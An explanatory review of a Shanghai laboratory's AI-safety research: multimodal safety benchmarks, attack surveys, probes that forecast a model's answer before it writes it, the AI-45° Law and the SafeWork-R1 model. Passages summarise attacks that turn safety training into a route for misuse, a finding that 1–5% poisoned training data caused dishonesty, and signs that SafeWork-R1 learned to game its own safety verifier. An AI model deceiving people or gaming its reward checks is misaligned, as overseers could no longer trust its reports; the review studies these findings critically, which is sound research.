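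Larger models show the same pattern. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that every model became substantially less safe under adversarial testing, despite strong results on standard benchmarks. In *CSR-Bench* (2026), which also covers Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, models' safety decisions were less stable when the danger was mainly in the image. In *VLSU* (2026), Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues argue that evaluations often miss cases where text and image are harmless separately but harmful together.

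Low refusal rates are harder to judge in the professional-advice scenarios, because a careful answer to a health question may do more good than a refusal. In July 2026, many models scored less than 0.10 out of 1 for advice in heavily regulated industries on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a text-only benchmark where 1 means refusing. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) uses MM-SafetyBench to test safety filters. It reports an F1 score, which penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms, of 0.71 for its new filter, compared with 0.22 to 0.61 for the other systems. The new filter scored 0.90 on another test. The MM-SafetyBench scores are open to the same doubt, because 708 of the benchmark's 1,680 questions are about politics or professional advice, and letting through a question about retirement planning is not obviously a mistake.

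### Two surveys of attacks and defences

Yang also co-wrote two surveys that appeared as preprints in February 2024. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, with Zhichen Dong as first author and Yang as third of five, covers text models. It divides attacks into those that use only the prompt and those that change the model's weights. It groups defences into safety alignment, guidance while the model generates its answer, and filters, and it groups evaluations into datasets and metrics. MM-SafetyBench would fit several of these categories, because it provides a dataset and a metric, its test items are attacks through the prompt, and its safety instruction is a form of guidance. The distinction between prompts and weights is useful in practice because a company that keeps its weights private has to worry mainly about prompts, whereas anyone with enough computing power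 can retrain an open model.

*Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (2024), by Xin Liu, Zhu and colleagues, covers models that also read images. Yang and Lan are again the corresponding authors. It covers evaluation, then attacks and defences, then open problems, so both surveys sort the field by what researchers do. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) instead sorts risks by how they arise, for example from a mismatch between how a model handles text and how it handles images. That seems a better fit for the failures found with VLSBench, which come from the combination of text and image.

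Yang also co-authored two attack papers led by Zhanhui Zhou. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) shows that safety training can backfire, so a model that refuses harmful requests may still be easy to misuse. *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) shows that checking training examples one at a time can miss harm that emerges only when a model combines them, although the effect was unstable and the attack was a proof of concept.

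### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

All these tests assess an answer after the model has written it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for signs of the answer beforehand. Dong and Zhou contributed equally, while Yang and Chaochao Lu supervised the group.

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation. The team saved these numbers, let the model write its answer, and recorded some feature of that answer, such as its length. They then trained a probe, a very small neural network, to predict the feature from the saved numbers. They used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them chat models and four the base versions, which have had no training in following instructions. There were six features:

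| Feature | What the probe had to predict | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Number of tokens | n/a |
| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in a maths solution | n/a |
| Character choice | Which of four animals would appear in a story | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Which of five options the model would pick after explaining | 20% |
| Answer confidence | Whether the model's answer would be correct | 50% |
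| Factual consistency | Whether the model would judge a claim correctly | 50% |

The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks, though Dong and colleagues give the margins only in charts. Their predictions of answer length and number of reasoning steps correlated strongly with the true numbers in chat models and more weakly in base models. The probes also beat chance on a different dataset for the same task, so they had not just learned the quirks of one set of prompts. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better.

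The method may make the probes look more accurate than they are. To get more data, the team added examples cut off partway through an answer, shortly before the key information appeared, when the text may already contain hints. A separate test at different points in the answer is reassuring because accuracy was high at the start, though it fell in the middle before rising again towards the end. That test covered only character choice and answer confidence.

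Dong and colleagues say a model is planning whenever a probe can predict such a feature better than trivially. This is a weak definition. A teacher can often tell from an exam question that a student will get it wrong, before the student has decided on an answer. Similarly, a probe might predict a wrong answer because the hidden representation records that the question is hard. Beating random guessing doesn't rule this out. A better baseline would be a separate model that sees only the prompt. To show that the model uses a plan, researchers would have to change the relevant part of the representation and see whether the answer changes to match. Dong and colleagues leave that causal question to future work.

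A safety monitor could be useful even if the model has no plan, because it only needs accurate predictions. Dong and colleagues suggest that a system could detect a likely error early and then stop, or look up documents before continuing. A developer could try to detect harmful answers the same way and block them before the user sees any text. The search methods in Yang's alignment work cannot do this because they need some text to score. The monitor would require access to the model's internal state, which outside users of a commercial model do not normally have. Harmfulness is also not one of the six features, so the developer would first have to train a probe for it and test that probe against jailbreaks designed to fool it.

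## The AI-45° Law and the model built to follow it

The position paper *Towards AI-45° Law*, from December 2024, argues that AI safety has fallen far behind capability and proposes that the two should advance at the same rate. Yang and colleagues call today's AI "crippled" because of this gap. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, equal progress would be a line at 45°. The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Yang is the first author, and Bowen Zhou, the laboratory's director, is the corresponding author.

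Zhou had presented the idea publicly five months earlier, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024. *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024) reported the speech in Xinmin Evening News. Zhou showed a graph on which capability grew exponentially, while safety techniques such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) were scattered and usually came as an afterthought. Zhou attributed this to safety research getting far less talent, computing power and commercial backing than capability research.

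The newspaper's account already includes the law's name and most of its content. It doesn't mention the red and yellow lines or the five levels of trustworthiness, so the paper may have added them, though a short article could easily have left them out. Zhou presented the core idea publicly before Yang did, and nothing published shows which parts Yang contributed. Zhou may also have drawn on others' work. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had published a similar graph shortly before the speech, with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other.

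### The lines and the ladder

In Zhou's version of the law, development can fluctuate around the line in the short term but should not stay below it (too little caution) or above it (too much) for long. Staying above it would hold back progress and industrial use.

The paper adds two thresholds. The red line is the boundary of catastrophic risk, which no system should cross, and the yellow line is an early warning before it. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper from the laboratory, links these thresholds to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

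To sort the research that could keep AI near the line, Yang and colleagues borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divides causal questions into three rungs. Association is about what goes with what, for example whether patients who take a drug recover more often. Intervention is about what happens if we act, such as giving the drug to everyone. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who recovered would have done so without the drug. The paper's "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" has a layer for each:

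| Layer | Pearl's rung | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | Make the model behave roughly as people intend | Training on example answers; removing dangerous knowledge |
| Intervenable | Intervention | Find out why the model behaves as it does, and correct it | Learning from feedback; studying the network's internal mechanisms |
| Reflectable | Counterfactuals | Have the model examine its own actions and their possible consequences | Reflecting on values; predicting the effects of actions |

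In July 2024 Zhou placed current technology mainly on the first layer, with some attempts at the second. By December OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the paper placed the state of the art partly on the third layer.

The safety layers match Pearl's rungs only loosely. Pearl's rungs are precisely separated, because observations alone generally aren't enough to determine what an intervention would do, and experiments alone aren't enough to determine what would have happened in an individual case. The safety layers have no such precise separation. Logogram asks why removing knowledge belongs on the first layer and learning from human feedback on the second, when both often involve similar fine-tuning. The laboratory has also been inconsistent. Zhou's speech put training on human preferences on the first layer, the paper put learning from feedback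 on the second, and Sun and colleagues put it back on the first. Yang's preference training work, such as MODPO, therefore changes layer from one version to the next.

The paper also defines five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A self-driving car, for instance, has to see a pedestrian, infer that the pedestrian is about to cross, and decide to brake. At the higher levels it would manage whole journeys without supervision and coordinate with other cars. *R²AI* uses a different set of five levels. It keeps alignment and intervention and splits reflection into three: imitating behaviour known to be safe, adapting safeguards through experience, and proving mathematically that the safeguards work.

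The paper ends with governance measures. In the speech, Zhou called for improvements at every stage of development, the involvement of many parties, and "agile" governance. Logogram concludes that the framework points to useful areas of research without giving a detailed plan. That seems fair, since several of the techniques the framework lists, including the study of a network's internal mechanisms, are still more research goals than tools a developer could rely on.

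### What does 45° mean?

The paper gives no units for either axis, and without units the angle means very little. If a model gains 10 points on a capability test and 10 on a safety test, both out of 100, the line between its old and new positions has a slope of 1, or 45°. If we score the same safety test out of 50, the slope falls to 0.5 and the angle to 27°, although the model is exactly the same. In general, multiplying the safety scale by $k$ changes the angle from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, where

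$$\tan\theta' = k\tan\theta.$$

Using percentages for both axes doesn't solve the problem, because a percentage depends on how hard the questions are. *R²AI* plots the capability and safety scores of leading models and finds that capability is well ahead, which it takes as evidence of a structural problem. But if the capability questions were harder, the same models would move left, towards the line or even above it, without being any safer. Percentages also have a ceiling. A model that answers 99% of a test safely can barely improve its safety score, while its capability can keep growing on other measures, such as the length of the tasks it can complete.

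The best defence of the law is that it is a "guiding principle", as the abstract calls it, and not something to be measured. On that reading, 45° means only that safety and capability should stay roughly in proportion. This still rules out building powerful systems first and making them safe later. It is less clear that safety and capability should grow at equal rates, even in this loose sense. A model that knows too little to help design a pathogen needs no safeguard against doing so, while a slightly more capable one might need a very strong safeguard. The red and yellow lines handle such jumps better than the diagonal because they can apply to one danger at a time.

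The law's allowance for temporary deviations is also harder to defend than it looks. Sun and colleagues call such deviations tolerable and warn that persistent dips below the line raise the risk of catastrophe, whereas staying above it may only slow innovation unnecessarily. Tolerating a short dip makes sense if people can repair the damage, but they also warn that a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible. They propose halting a system that shows red-line behaviour and rebuilding it from a version verified as safe, which works only if someone notices the behaviour in time. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI that acts in the physical world, adopts the law for systems in laboratories and power plants and permits short-term fluctuation there as well, even though a short dip in these places could do lasting harm.

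### From a principle to risk zones

The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), guided by the law, uses the two thresholds to sort models into three zones for each of seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. This sorting does not require the 45° angle. Models in the green zone need only routine monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and development or deployment of those in the red zone should be suspended. Every model tested was in the green or yellow zone.

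Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) again names the law as its guide. It covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and updates the tests for five of the risks. It found that making just 1–5% of a model's training data faulty was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas, and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection against AI agents picking up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools. Lu and Bowen Zhou are among the authors, but Yang is not. Researchers at the laboratory were still citing the law in *ReSI* (October 2026), a follow-up to *R²AI*.

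### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

SafeWork-R1, from July 2025, was the laboratory's attempt to show the law working in a single model. The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open multimodal model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it further in four stages:

1. The model studied long worked solutions, many of them written by more capable models. The team had filtered out wrong and repetitive ones.
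2. Reinforcement learning then trained general ability alone, followed by general ability, safety and values together. The team chose this order because models tended to forget safety if training on harder tasks came afterwards. The safety data included harmful requests reworded as jailbreaks.
3. The next stage encouraged shorter reasoning. For general questions, the team sorted the model's sampled answers by length, then gave the shorter half a small bonus and the longer half a small penalty. The reason was partly safety, because a model's reasoning often contains sensitive material even when its final answer is harmless.
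4. Finally, the model learned to search for information, read what it found and state how confident it was. Whenever its confidence was too unreliable a guide to its accuracy, the training automatically gave reliability more weight.

Three separate models, called verifiers, judged safety, values and knowledge. The knowledge verifier learned to penalize lucky guesses, meaning correct answers given with little confidence.

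The fourth stage produced one of the report's best results. On four tests that require searching for information, average accuracy rose from 26% to 43%, and the share of confidently wrong answers fell from 43% to 8%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but 46% of its answers were confidently wrong.

The team also used value models to guide the model as it writes. At each step the system considers four possible continuations. Three value models score each one, for safety, values and knowledge respectively, and a small "gating" model sets the weight of each score based on the prompt. In an example with invented numbers, a refusal scores 0.9 for safety, 0.8 for values and 0.3 for knowledge, and a detailed answer scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the request looks dangerous and the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the refusal has the higher weighted total, 0.83 to 0.29. If it looks like chemistry homework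 and the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the detailed answer has the higher total, 0.78 to 0.41.

This part builds on Yang's earlier work. *SafeWork-R1* cites Weak-to-Strong Search for the step-by-step search and Integrated Value Guidance for its method of training the value models. On the laboratory's own prompts, guidance raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8 and accuracy on knowledge questions from 49.2% to 54.3%. The team concedes that the advantage on knowledge is less decisive, especially against best-of-N sampling with the same computation. They suggest that refusals are easier to steer towards because they are much more alike than good informative answers are.

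### Did safety and capability rise together?

The headline results are average gains of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general benchmarks, compared with the base model. These appear to be relative gains, because the increases in percentage points are smaller. The average rose from 63.4% to 89.2% across the four benchmarks in the main safety table, and from 61.2% to 68.9% across five general benchmarks.

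Plotted as they stand, the headline gains give a slope of about 3.5, or 74°. A steep climb would be the right course for a model that starts far below the line, which is where the laboratory believes today's models are. But the averages tell a different story if we take them at face value. They put the base model slightly above the line already, at 61.2 for capability and 63.4 for safety, and they put SafeWork-R1 20 points above it, where the law says development should not stay for long. It would be silly to criticize the model for this, since scores on unrelated tests have no common scale. For the same reason, the scores can't show that the model follows the law. Choosing different tests can produce almost any angle:

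| Safety test (gain in points) | General test (gain in points) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four (+25.8) | Average of five (+7.7) | 73° |
| SIUO, harmless inputs that invite unsafe answers (+52.3) | MathVista, visual mathematics (+1.3) | 89° |
| MM-SafetyBench (+21.6) | Olympiad problems (+19.5) | 48° |
| XSTest, harmless requests that look dangerous (+8.0) | Olympiad problems (+19.5) | 22° |

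The report better supports the more modest claim that safety and capability do not have to trade off, which Xuhong Wang, one of the project's core leads, puts at the centre of a summary of *SafeWork-R1*. The model improved on all nine benchmarks behind the two averages, but its score on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The team describes this as no significant drop, but it is larger than the gain on four of the five general tests. Safety training may not have caused the drop, because the model was also being trained to reason at length. The reasoning training also makes the general gains hard to interpret, since they might have been larger without the safety training. Comparing the model with one that had only the reasoning training would be more informative than comparing it with the base model.

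There are also reasons to be cautious about the safety scores. The laboratory tested its own model, partly on MM-SafetyBench, which Yang co-wrote. It also matched the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data to those of the evaluation benchmarks. The same verifier supplied rewards during training and judged the jailbreak tests, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that the verifier scores well. The verifier rated 90.2% of the model's responses to multi-turn attacks as harmless, up from 60.6% for the base model. When the team read some of the conversations, they found that the verifier had not given high harm scores to some answers with harmful content.

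SafeWork-R1 averaged 89.2% on the four safety benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4.1 (84.1%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (81.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (75.3%). Newer models have since superseded all three, so the comparison doesn't cover current models.

The team also looks for evidence that safety has become part of the model's reasoning. At certain words, such as "remember" and "avoid", the model's internal state suddenly carries much more information about a safe reference answer. The team calls these jumps "safety aha moments". On the law's own ladder, this evidence shows only association, like the probe results in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*.

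Logogram doubts that SafeWork-R1 is a new approach, because fine-tuning on worked reasoning followed by reinforcement learning is the standard method for leading models. The laboratory's own definitions support this criticism. *R²AI* classes safety fine-tuning after development as "Make AI Safe", the approach the laboratory wants to move away from. SafeWork-R1 began as a finished model from another developer, and the team added the safety training afterwards.

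Yang was one of four "Leads" on the project, with Bo Zhang, Xingcheng Xu and Yizhuo Ding. The report defines a Lead as someone who managed a sub-team throughout the project. Leads ranked above the contributors and below the nine "Core Leads", who were each responsible for a major workstream. The report lists people only by role, without connecting them to particular parts of the work, so it does not show which sub-team Yang managed. The value-model guidance is a reasonable guess, because it draws on two of Yang's papers, and a joint first author of one of them, Zhixuan Liu, was a core contributor to the project.
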